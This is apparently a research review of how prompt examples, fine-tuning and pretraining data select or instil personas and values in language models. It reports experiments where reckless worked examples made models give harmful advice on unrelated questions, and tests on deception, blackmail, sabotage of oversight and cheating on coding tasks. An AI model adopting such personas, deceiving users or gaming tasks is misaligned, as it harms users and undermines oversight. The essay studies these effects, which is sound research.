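Nikita Afonin and colleagues found that harmful examples can also cause emergent misalignment when they appear only in the prompt. Such a prompt both exposes the model to harmful text and gives it a pattern to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

The researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about either money or extreme sports, using two formats. In the worked-example format, each answer followed its original question, and the prompt ended with a new question and a space for its answer. In the document format, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without their questions. The researchers used ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject and asked 64 test questions after each set. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply from 0 to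 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 50.

| Subject of the eight answers | Test questions | Misaligned after worked examples | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Extreme sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

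Across all 64 questions, the gaps were 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports (calculated before rounding). All ten sets produced a gap in the same direction, which would happen only about twice in a thousand tries if the presentation made no difference.

None of the 35 unrelated questions involved money, physical danger, health, crime or people in crisis, so the examples had affected more than advice on their own subject. The gap was even larger on 35 new questions that the researchers chose to bring out character traits. One was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the worked examples, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases and gradually getting to know people.

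Two people also rated 320 of the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their few disagreements. They judged 31.3% of replies misaligned after finance examples and 26.3% after sports examples, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents. The gap therefore doesn't depend on using an AI judge.

### An instruction to continue the pattern

The worked examples differed from the documents in layout as well as in what they invited the model to do. Liu and colleagues therefore presented one set of finance answers in several other ways:

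| Presentation of the eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Worked examples, with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

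The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the labels distanced the assistant from the answers. A plain instruction to keep the same style, attitude and way of deciding had a much bigger effect, and it worked even on documents.

The instruction produced no misaligned replies when the researchers replaced the reckless documents with careful ones of the same length. They also tried describing a reckless character in words, with no examples. On the full set of questions, a description produced 68.8% misaligned replies for finance, compared with 41.4% for worked examples in the same experiment. So a short description could supply everything the examples did, much as Reynolds and McDonell argued about translation.

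An instruction could also prevent the effect. In another test, users' messages told Gemini to follow the harmful text, and 40% to 56% of its replies were misaligned. When the researchers added a system message telling it to treat the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 replies in any condition was misaligned.

### Models that did not change

Only some models show the effect clearly. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 10.9% of the time after finance examples and never after the documents. Kimi K2.5 showed almost no gap for finance and a small one after examples that stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap, but the researchers collected only 32 replies per condition from each, too few to rule out a misalignment rate of several per cent.

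Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 examples. They mostly refused or became incoherent. Even in a susceptible model, the source of the text could matter. When told to continue, Grok gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time if the finance answers appeared as its own earlier turns, but 1.0% if they appeared as a software tool's output. Gemini followed the answers in both cases.

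### Evidence about the speaker, or a request from the user

The Bayesian account explains the difference between examples and documents well. Suppose the prior probability that an adviser is reckless is 1%, and a reckless adviser is three times as likely as a careful one to write each harmful answer. Eight answers in the adviser's own voice would raise the probability to 98.5%. Answers quoted in a document are much weaker evidence, because a careful person may also keep a file of bad advice. If each quoted answer were only 1.1 times as likely to appear in a reckless adviser's prompt as in a careful one's, eight would raise the probability to 2.1%.

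The spread to unrelated questions also suggests that the examples selected a whole character. Eight answers about investing contain nothing about moving abroad, so what a reckless person would say about it must have come from the model's weights. In one test, two finance examples made 40.6% of Gemini's coherent replies misaligned, about the same as eight did, and two answers are too little text to teach a character from scratch.

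But adding more examples eventually reduced the rate, to 7.8% with 64 examples. Under the simple Bayesian formula, each harmful answer should instead make the reckless character more probable. Refusals rose as the rate fell, so Gemini may have begun to treat the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it. The test used only one collection of answers, so the drop could also be due to those particular examples.

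Real conversation history is a bigger problem for the Bayesian account. When Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers in genuine assistant turns, with no instruction to continue, Gemini's misalignment rate was only 4.8% for finance and 1.0% for sports. Worked examples had produced rates between 53% and 68% on the same 35 trait-related questions. This is surprising if the model is inferring who is speaking, because an assistant's own earlier turns ought to be excellent evidence of that. Perhaps post-training gives the usual assistant such a high prior in a real conversation that eight bad turns can't overcome it. It is at least as plausible that a list of examples ending in a blank looks like a request to fill the blank in the same way.

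Ordinary instruction-following may therefore explain part of the effect, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It would explain why documents that gave almost no evidence about the speaker had the largest effect once the instruction was added. But the instruction didn't tell Gemini what a reckless investor's attitude implies for someone lonely in a new country. Even if Gemini was only following the instruction, it had to get that from its weights. Instruction-following and the Bayesian account give different reasons why the model adopted the character, but both are compatible with the character having come from pretraining.

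The gradient-descent account fits these results least well. It depends on the pairing of questions with answers, yet documents without questions produced the highest rate when the instruction was present, and correctly paired questions and answers had no effect when labelled as bad examples. The account doesn't predict that a label would cancel the effect completely, though an inner learner might represent labelled examples differently. It also doesn't explain why 64 examples would train a model less than two examples do.

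The vector account predicts that one internal shift could affect replies on every subject. In gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model, Liu and colleagues found a direction that tracked the combination of harmful text and an instruction to continue. Unlike Anthropic's persona vectors, it didn't control the behaviour. Pushing the activations away from it lowered the misalignment rate from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but this effect was no clearer than that of random directions. Pushing towards it didn't increase misalignment. The direction may reflect that combination without causing the misaligned replies.

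### Harmless facts that bring out a harmful character

Harmful content was necessary in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but harmless examples can also change a model's replies to unrelated questions. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and taste in music, as answers to personal questions. None of the facts identified him on its own. After about six, the model identified itself as Hitler about half the time. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 on five unrelated questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a wider set of 38.

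This is strong evidence for locating, because none of the values in the replies appeared in the facts. The failures also support locating. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names caused essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples, although earlier researchers had produced such changes by fine-tuning on the same lists. Berczi and colleagues think a prompt works only if the pretraining data contained a coherent, widely represented character that fits the facts. They also accept that the models often detected what the user wanted and were largely role-playing.

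### Why prompting and training spread differently

Attribution also matters in training, but less. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone with a particular belief about themselves. They then measured how much more often the models chose replies expressing that belief in kinds of question the training hadn't covered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

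The worksheet therefore kept about half of the effect, whereas documents in Gemini's prompt kept about 2%. The two experiments measured different things, but a difference in this direction makes sense because training pushes a model to produce certain words, whoever is supposed to be speaking, while a model that only reads them in a prompt can discount them as somebody else's. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* adds that fine-tuned behaviour tends to stay within the training context unless that context resembles the model's default persona.

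Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that fine-tuned models haven't simply switched to an evil character. The further a question was from the insecure training code in the model's internal representations, the less evil the reply, with an average correlation of −0.75. With eight evil answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the correlation was +0.43, so evil didn't fade with distance. Prompting therefore seems more like selecting a whole character than fine-tuning does. But the researchers apparently still measured distance from the insecure code, which was unrelated to the examples in the prompt. Measuring distance from those examples would make the comparison fairer.

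### Whether good examples spread in the same way

Nobody seems to have properly tested the reverse case, in which a few good answers on one subject improve a model's replies on unrelated ones. Gemini gave no misaligned replies with or without Liu and colleagues' careful documents, so their test couldn't have shown an improvement.

The sixteen honest answers given to censored models come closer, but random chat helped those models too. Casademunt and colleagues also used answers that each censored model had written itself, and adding more of them didn't reliably make the model more truthful. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that earlier refusals in a conversation sometimes make further refusals more likely, but a model can repeat one behaviour without changing more widely.

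Berczi and colleagues provide the best evidence that good answers in a prompt can improve a model's answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then added ordinary assistant answers to the prompt, such as an explanation that an AI has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment on unrelated questions after two rounds of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. They contained no moral advice, so they seem to have restored the model's usual assistant persona along with its values. The result doesn't show that examples can make the assistant better than it was before fine-tuning.

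Good behaviour clearly does spread in fine-tuning. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe replies to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained it on good answers to requests about either harassment or illegal acts, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even the least successful version gave unsafe replies about 56 percentage points less often across a wide range of requests. Models trained on consequentialist answers also agreed more with utilitarian statements, while those trained on duty-based answers agreed more with statements about moral rules. A general shift towards being a good assistant wouldn't explain that difference.

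The effect on unrelated questions can be much smaller when a model already behaves well. A student experiment, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, found that training a small Llama model on good answers about medical ethics raised its alignment score on environmental policy from 77.6 to 82.4. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the model answering questions more directly.

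A fair test of prompting would need a model that behaves badly enough to have room for improvement. Researchers could give it eight careful answers about money, then ask about loneliness and environmental policy. They could repeat the test with unrelated chat of the same length, to measure how much of any improvement came from the longer prompt, and with the same answers presented as documents, to see whether it mattered who was speaking.

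## Models whose training data lacked what the examples show

The language models in the experiments so far were trained mostly on the modern web, so their training data probably included text by people who held whatever value the examples showed. A vintage model, pretrained only on text from before a chosen date, allows a more direct test because its training data should not include anything that people wrote about only later.

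In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion weights. They pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training, but trained it on text from the web.

### Python for a model from 1930

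Python dates from 1991, and there were no digital computers in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave several pairs of vintage and modern models a few Python functions in the prompt and asked them to write new ones to solve problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt worked.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text included code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct programs were either simple one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

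The most interesting solution involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". The prompt included the encoding function, which changes each letter with this expression:

`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

The problem was to write the function that decodes the result. The model copied the expression and changed one character:

`chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

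Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Julius Caesar used ciphers of this kind, so talkie's training data probably described them, and it certainly covered the fact that subtraction undoes addition, but the Python came from the prompt. If the model did connect the idea of an inverse to the Python, it applied an old idea to a notation it had never seen. Xie and colleagues thought this kind of generalisation might be possible for concepts missing from pretraining.

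It could also have been lucky. The expression has three plus or minus signs, and flipping the first one gives the right answer. Suppose a model copied the expression and flipped one sign at random in only 3% of its attempts. Each attempt would have a 1% chance of success, and 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A problem that needed two changes, neither of which worked without the other, would be harder to solve by luck.

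The solution also doesn't show that talkie learned to program. Producing it required only identifying which part of the line to reverse, not knowing what `ord` or `%` does. Small networks can learn new regression rules from a prompt once their training tasks are varied enough, but talkie learned little Python from a few functions even though its training text was very varied.

Some of the gap between talkie and its twin comes from differences unrelated to Python. Old text has to be scanned, which introduces many errors. In controlled tests, training on ordinary scans gave 30% of the performance of training on human-transcribed text, or 70% after simple cleaning. The twin also does better on standard knowledge tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only roughly halves its lead. A weaker model would probably learn less from its prompt whatever the subject.

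### Later facts in the old text

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult, because a library may have the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The version with 13 billion weights has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

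This probably matters little for the Python test, since a new preface to an old novel is unlikely to include computer code. It matters more for values, because training data that includes text about the United Nations may also include some writing about human rights from after 1945.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from the text. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they used only answers built from words in the historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". They still don't claim to have removed every leak. TypewriterLM is also weaker than talkie, scoring 43.3% on a set of easy science questions to talkie's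 55.8%.

The post-training of talkie was less strict. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers and trained the model on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that using modern models this way makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this kind of training, the smaller version answered in lists, as modern websites often do. The base model would therefore be the safer choice for an experiment on values.

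### Moral verdicts from before 1931

A vintage model expresses different values from a modern one. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences about twelve contested subjects, including contraception, the death penalty and women in high political office. Each model gave a one-word verdict and then a reason. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each item and generally kept one that took the model's most common position.

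The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve subjects. Talkie wrote that spanking a child who misbehaves was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and that marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The models' disagreement on ten of twelve questions probably overstates how much they disagree in general, because the researchers had looked for contested moral questions. They also made GPT-5.5 choose a side, since it often avoided taking one. The answers from talkie may not match the opinion of an average person in 1930 either. They agreed with the oldest available Gallup polls on only five of eight questions. Opinion may have changed by the time of those polls, which date from the mid-1930s or later, but books and newspapers also give more space to the views of people who could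 get into print.

The volunteers who chatted with talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by a different standard. So the model already had a principle that implied some modern verdicts but didn't apply it consistently.

### Giving talkie a later view

Yakura and colleagues studied how talking with talkie affects people's picture of the past, so they did not try to change the model's moral views. Researchers could try to change those views with examples alone, which would bear directly on whether examples can teach a value. They could show the base model a dozen moral cases with present-day verdicts, then ask it about cases on other subjects.

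The main difficulty is choosing a value that the training data lacked, since most of the ideas in modern morality were in print by 1930. John Stuart Mill argued for each person's authority over their own body and mind in 1859, and for the equality of women in 1869. If examples made talkie approve of women in high office, they might only have located a view like Mill's that it had already learned.

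A view that combines old ideas in a less familiar way would be a better choice. In the 1920s, many campaigners for birth control also favoured eugenics, while Catholic writers tended to oppose both contraception and compulsory sterilisation. Most people in Britain or America today accept contraception and reject compulsory sterilisation. The examples could present contraception and married women taking jobs as acceptable, and a doctor operating on someone who has refused as wrong. The researchers would then ask talkie about compulsory sterilisation. If the examples had located the values of a typical 1920s reformer, talkie's answer would favour it. If talkie had inferred the principle behind the verdicts, its answer would oppose it. Opposition wouldn't be conclusive, though, because the examples could have located the values of a strict follower of Mill, who might also object.

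The researchers could also choose a question that didn't exist in 1930, such as whether surgeons may take organs from a patient whose brain has died but whose heart is still beating. No one could have had a settled view on this, but people had already written a great deal about consent, respect for the dead and the duty to save lives. A model that learned the modern view from examples would still be combining ideas it already had.

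The answer is therefore unlikely to be a simple yes or no, and the number of examples each model needs would be more informative. If the modern twin adopted the view after three examples, while talkie needed sixty and improved gradually, talkie would probably have assembled an outlook that its twin only had to locate. If both needed three, the modern outlook would seem to have been available by 1930.

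If talkie failed altogether, it might be too weak, or its prior on the value might be zero. A third set of examples could help distinguish these explanations. It would show a view that talkie normally rejects but that its training data certainly contains, such as that a gentleman should answer an insult with a duel. If a few of these examples made talkie defend duelling consistently, but sixty examples of the modern view couldn't make it adopt that view, weakness alone would be a poor explanation for the failure.

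The experiment would need other controls. Some test cases should be ones that people in 1930 and people today would judge the same way, such as stealing from a blind man, because a model could match many modern verdicts just by reversing its own. The scrambling test would show whether the model was learning from how the examples pair cases with verdicts. Repeating the experiment on TypewriterLM would reduce the worry that text written after the war had leaked into the training data, though TypewriterLM is a weaker model.

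### Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI

Researchers can also remove a subject from modern text and add back their own version of it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with writing about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For the filtered version, they removed most discussion of AI and stories about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. For other versions, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs in difficult situations behaved either well or badly.

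Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. The researchers wrote some questions from articles about AI safety and some from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only situations from the article questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns are for the article questions after post-training, when the prompt said either "You are an AI assistant" or "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

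| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, with good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 9% |
| Filtered, with good AIs added | 4% | 4% | 11% | 7% |

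Adding good examples to the pretraining text worked much better than removing bad ones. It also worked on the textbook questions, which no documents covered, so the models hadn't just memorised answers.

The filtered model scored above chance although its training data contained very little about AI. That data still described honest employees and reliable doctors, and the model may have generalized from them to AI. On personality questions, however, its answers stayed closer to chance than those of the other models, and Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

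Changing the prompt had little effect on the post-trained models. Calling the assistant helpful, honest and harmless lowered the filtered model's rate by only 4 percentage points and the unfiltered model's by 7.5, whereas adding the documents to unfiltered text had lowered the rate by 29 points under the plainer prompt. This fits the view that a prompt can only elicit what training has made available. But the same change of prompt lowered Llama-2 7B's rate by 11 points, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

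These prompts were also brief descriptions, and examples might do more. Researchers could put a few dozen of the documents about good AIs in the filtered model's prompt. If its rate fell to about 10%, the examples would have lowered it nearly as much as billions of tokens of pretraining. If it stayed near 30%, that would be fairly good evidence that this kind of good behaviour has to come from the weights. Old text would also lack AIs that accept correction, although even talkie's training data could include rebellious machines. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers called robots revolt, was in English by 1923.

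### How far the effect reaches

The added documents were very close in subject to the test. When Tice and colleagues instead used stories about kind AIs in other settings, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the models improved much less. A model may therefore learn what AIs do in discussions of AI safety without acquiring a general tendency to behave well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, supports this concern. The researchers trained copies of a pretrained model, about the size of the company's earlier reasoning model o4-mini, on 230,000 of the same documents about either good or bad AIs. A third copy saw neither kind. They then trained all three to reason, without any safety training that could hide the effect.

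On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than before. In chat tests, which covered deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight, the copy trained on text about good AIs and the copy trained on text about bad AIs mostly scored about the same. Both did as well as the third copy or better, so training on text about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in it behaved well. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could complete only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

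This is better evidence about deployed systems than the original result, because the model was more capable and the tests were more varied, but it doesn't rule out the method. OpenAI tested only one kind of document, added the documents only after pretraining, and acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Values acquired from documents can fade too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so the format may not explain the difference. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Most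 of the effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment survived more than two million post-training conversations, perhaps because they had trained on billions of tokens of documents.

### Values that prompts did not move

Some values may resist prompting even when the training text contains them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They converted the answers into scores for ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement, benevolence and tradition. They asked each question in 625 situations combining different levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk and rank.

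The situations changed the models' value scores most for power, stimulation and hedonism, and hardly at all for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and benevolence.

The researchers then asked what it would take to change each value in two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which gave them 20 pairs of a model and a value. They sorted the pairs by the cheapest method that seemed sufficient:

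| Cheapest method judged sufficient | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A prompt | 12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 |
| Further pretraining | 1 |

Another of the paper's tables puts one of the five fine-tuning pairs in the prompt class. The boundaries between these classes are less firm than they look. Prompting shifted Qwen's stimulation score by 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, easily enough to count as a change, but Zhang and colleagues put it in the fine-tuning class because fine-tuning shifted it by 0.875. The prompt figures are also hard to reconcile with the results for all the models. Benevolence hardly moved in those results, but in Llama-3.2-3B it has the highest prompt figure of the ten values.

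The class of values that only further pretraining can change is therefore mostly hypothetical. The researchers put only Qwen's score for tradition in it, and did so by default, because methods that take less compute had not shifted the score enough. They describe how to choose texts for further pretraining but report no results from doing it.

Even in this one case, the value came close to counting as changed. The figures for tradition were 0.192 for a prompt, 0.143 for reasoning and 0.227 for the more effective kind of fine-tuning. The threshold was between 0.240 and 0.263, judging by how the researchers classified the other values. When they repeated the test with a different dataset, a shift of 0.215 was enough for another value to count as changed.

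Qwen's training text must have contained plenty of traditional people, so the model probably has the value. Post-training may have made its usual answers hard to shift, or the prompts may have been poor. The prompts described situations or gave instructions, and a set of answers from a devout grandmother might have worked better. Trying those answers on Qwen's base model as well would help show whether post-training was responsible.

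## Whether prompting changes what a model holds or only what it says

An actor playing Charles Darwin can say that an invisible aether carries light without believing it. Prompting a language model to speak as Darwin might likewise change only what it says, or it might change which statements the model internally treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by reading the model's activations.

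### Reading truth from activations

The researchers trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for 1,600 plain statements, half of them true. The probe finds a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones, and gives any new statement a raw score s according to its position along that direction. They then rescaled the scores:

score = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

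A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. If falsehoods averaged −3 and truths averaged 1, a statement at −2 would score 0.25.

They chose ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they used 120 statements the person would have believed but that we now know to be false, and 120 falsehoods on similar topics the person would have rejected. If role-play only made a model more credulous, both sets would score higher.

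They induced the characters in four ways. The first was a system prompt. The second was a prompt with up to 32 facts about the person's life, in the same format as the facts that made Llama identify itself as Hitler. The third was fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. The fourth was longer character training, which teaches the model to prefer in-character replies over its usual ones and to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment by training on bad medical advice.

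The researchers also ran two tests of behaviour. In both, they wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply. They then either said that many experts disagreed and asked whether the model was sure, or asked a new question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
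| Longer character training | +0.12 to +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The truth scores aren't perfectly comparable. The range for character training comes from two layers and measures the rise relative to falsehoods the person would have rejected. The score for emergent misalignment is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

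Models given only a prompt defended the character's beliefs less often than any of the trained models. The 32 facts raised the probe's raw score for those beliefs by 0.46 relative to the matched falsehoods, about half the 0.93 increase from fine-tuning on answers in character. But even after fine-tuning, the beliefs had a rescaled score of 0.43, nearer to false than to true. The fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim while still talking like the character.

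This is good evidence that role-play changes a model's words much more than its representation of facts. The evidence is weaker for in-context examples than for the other methods, because the examples often failed to produce the character. Even with 32 facts, the model identified itself as the person only about half the time. The rate was 80 to 100% for famous people and zero for obscure ones. The evidence also concerns facts rather than values, and people with different values, such as a narcissist and a kind person, can agree about everything in physics.

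Models with emergent misalignment also defended false statements on neutral subjects, so part of the 56% reflects a general tendency to stand by false claims. Their truth scores changed more selectively, rising by 0.29 for denials of atrocities but only 0.01 for ordinary false facts. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play. With equal numbers of examples, Llama defended 46 to 49% of its false claims after bad medical advice, but only 2 to 3% after training to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace.

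Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a historical character selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's view of the world. However, they produced emergent misalignment only by training, so we don't know whether reckless examples in a prompt would do the same. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a control that could answer this, a "told copy", which is an untrained copy of the model that gets the training examples in its prompt and takes the same tests. If a copy of Llama with the medical advice in its prompt also gave higher truth scores to denials of atrocities, prompting could change what a model holds as deeply as training does.

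### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Truth probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Before any role-play, the historical beliefs had an average score of about 0.38, well above that of a typical falsehood, presumably because they sound scientific. A statement's score also predicted behaviour only modestly. The fine-tuned models defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average, and 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below.

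A more serious problem is that the direction itself may change meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on the yes/no answers of Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. The factuality probe then scored false answers as more "factual" than true ones, and a probe for ethics also reversed.

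These probes may have been tracking whichever answer the prompt called for. The researchers trained a more reliable truth probe that also worked on opposite day, and applied it to a replayed conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. Scores for answers about basic science stayed about the same. But on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", the probe came to score "yes" as more factual than "no", which the researchers counted as the factual answer. In a scripted debate between two models, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much smaller effect.

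A prompt can therefore move a truth direction a long way, at least on the subject under discussion. This seems to conflict with the small shifts in the historical study. The two probes took readings at different points, one at the end of a statement in the user's turn and the other at the model's answer, which may explain some of the difference. However, Sturgeon and colleagues found similar results when they moved their statements into the model's turn.

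Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and its underlying beliefs hadn't changed. The rapid switching in the debate supports this. The switching also means the probe's readings depended on who was speaking, so they can't show what the model would hold apart from any speaker. The reversal of the ethics probe would be the most relevant result for values, but the researchers didn't repeat it with a more robust probe.

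### Post-training as selecting a character

The persona selection model extends the locating view from prompts to post-training. For each training example, Marks and colleagues propose asking what sort of character would give this reply to this request. Training on the example should then make the assistant more like that character.

A stricter version holds that fine-tuning is conditioning. The model starts with a prior over characters c, and each request xᵢ with its reply yᵢ counts as evidence:

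p(c | training) ∝ p(c) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, c)

This is Bayes' rule, as in the account of prompting. Training would differ from prompting mainly in that its effect lasts after the examples are removed.

Inoculation prompting, which keeps training on insecure code from making a model broadly misaligned, is some of the best evidence for this view. Suppose that 1% of possible assistants are malicious, and that a malicious one is thirty times as likely as a decent one to slip a security flaw into code when nobody asked for one. One such example raises the probability of malice to 23%, and a second raises it to 90%. But if the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the probability stays at 1%. Inoculation prompting adds such a request to the training prompts. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which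 teaches acting and, unlike praise for real bullying, doesn't teach the child to bully.

But a plainer explanation is that a request for insecure code already makes the model likely to write it, so gradient descent has less to correct and changes the weights less. Anthropic's researchers gave a similar explanation for why adding an evil vector during training protected models from becoming evil. Both explanations may be right, so inoculation prompting is weaker evidence for characters than it first seems.

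The difference between the request and the character may also help explain the historical study's results. The models fine-tuned on in-character answers had a system prompt naming the person, so they could learn to talk like Darwin when told they were Darwin. Bad medical advice normally has no such label, so the assistant itself is the obvious source.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants trained on stories picked up the behaviour of whichever character was most like an assistant. The same happened with base models playing characters that existed only because of a few examples in the prompt. Apparently, a character located by examples can absorb traits from training in much the same way as the usual assistant.

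### A coin that lands the assistant's way

Marks and colleagues also report a result that the conditioning view doesn't predict. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decided the model's task. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stopped just before the user said how the coin had landed. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

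The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of preferred and disliked tasks, switching which side of the coin led to which task. The trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to its preferred task. The base model typically stayed near 50%.

If post-training only told the model what kind of character the assistant is, the model should still have given heads and tails equal probability, because the assistant's character doesn't affect how a user's coin lands. The words were also the user's, not the assistant's. Training seems to have left a preference in the network that affects text outside the assistant's own lines.

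The coin result has several possible explanations. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has aims of its own and only plays the assistant, so it could have acquired preferences that match the assistant's. On the "operating system" view, the network is a simulator with no aims, and the result comes from the assistant's traits carrying over into other text. A third possibility is that the network has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the assistant would like.

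The "router" view, which falls between the shoggoth and operating system views, is that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user even though none of its characters has lied.

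Marks and colleagues think their observations do little to decide between these views. They count the coin as evidence against the extreme position that a trained model still only predicts text. But they note that trained models usually behave like base models outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file. An agent with strong aims of its own would probably behave more consistently.

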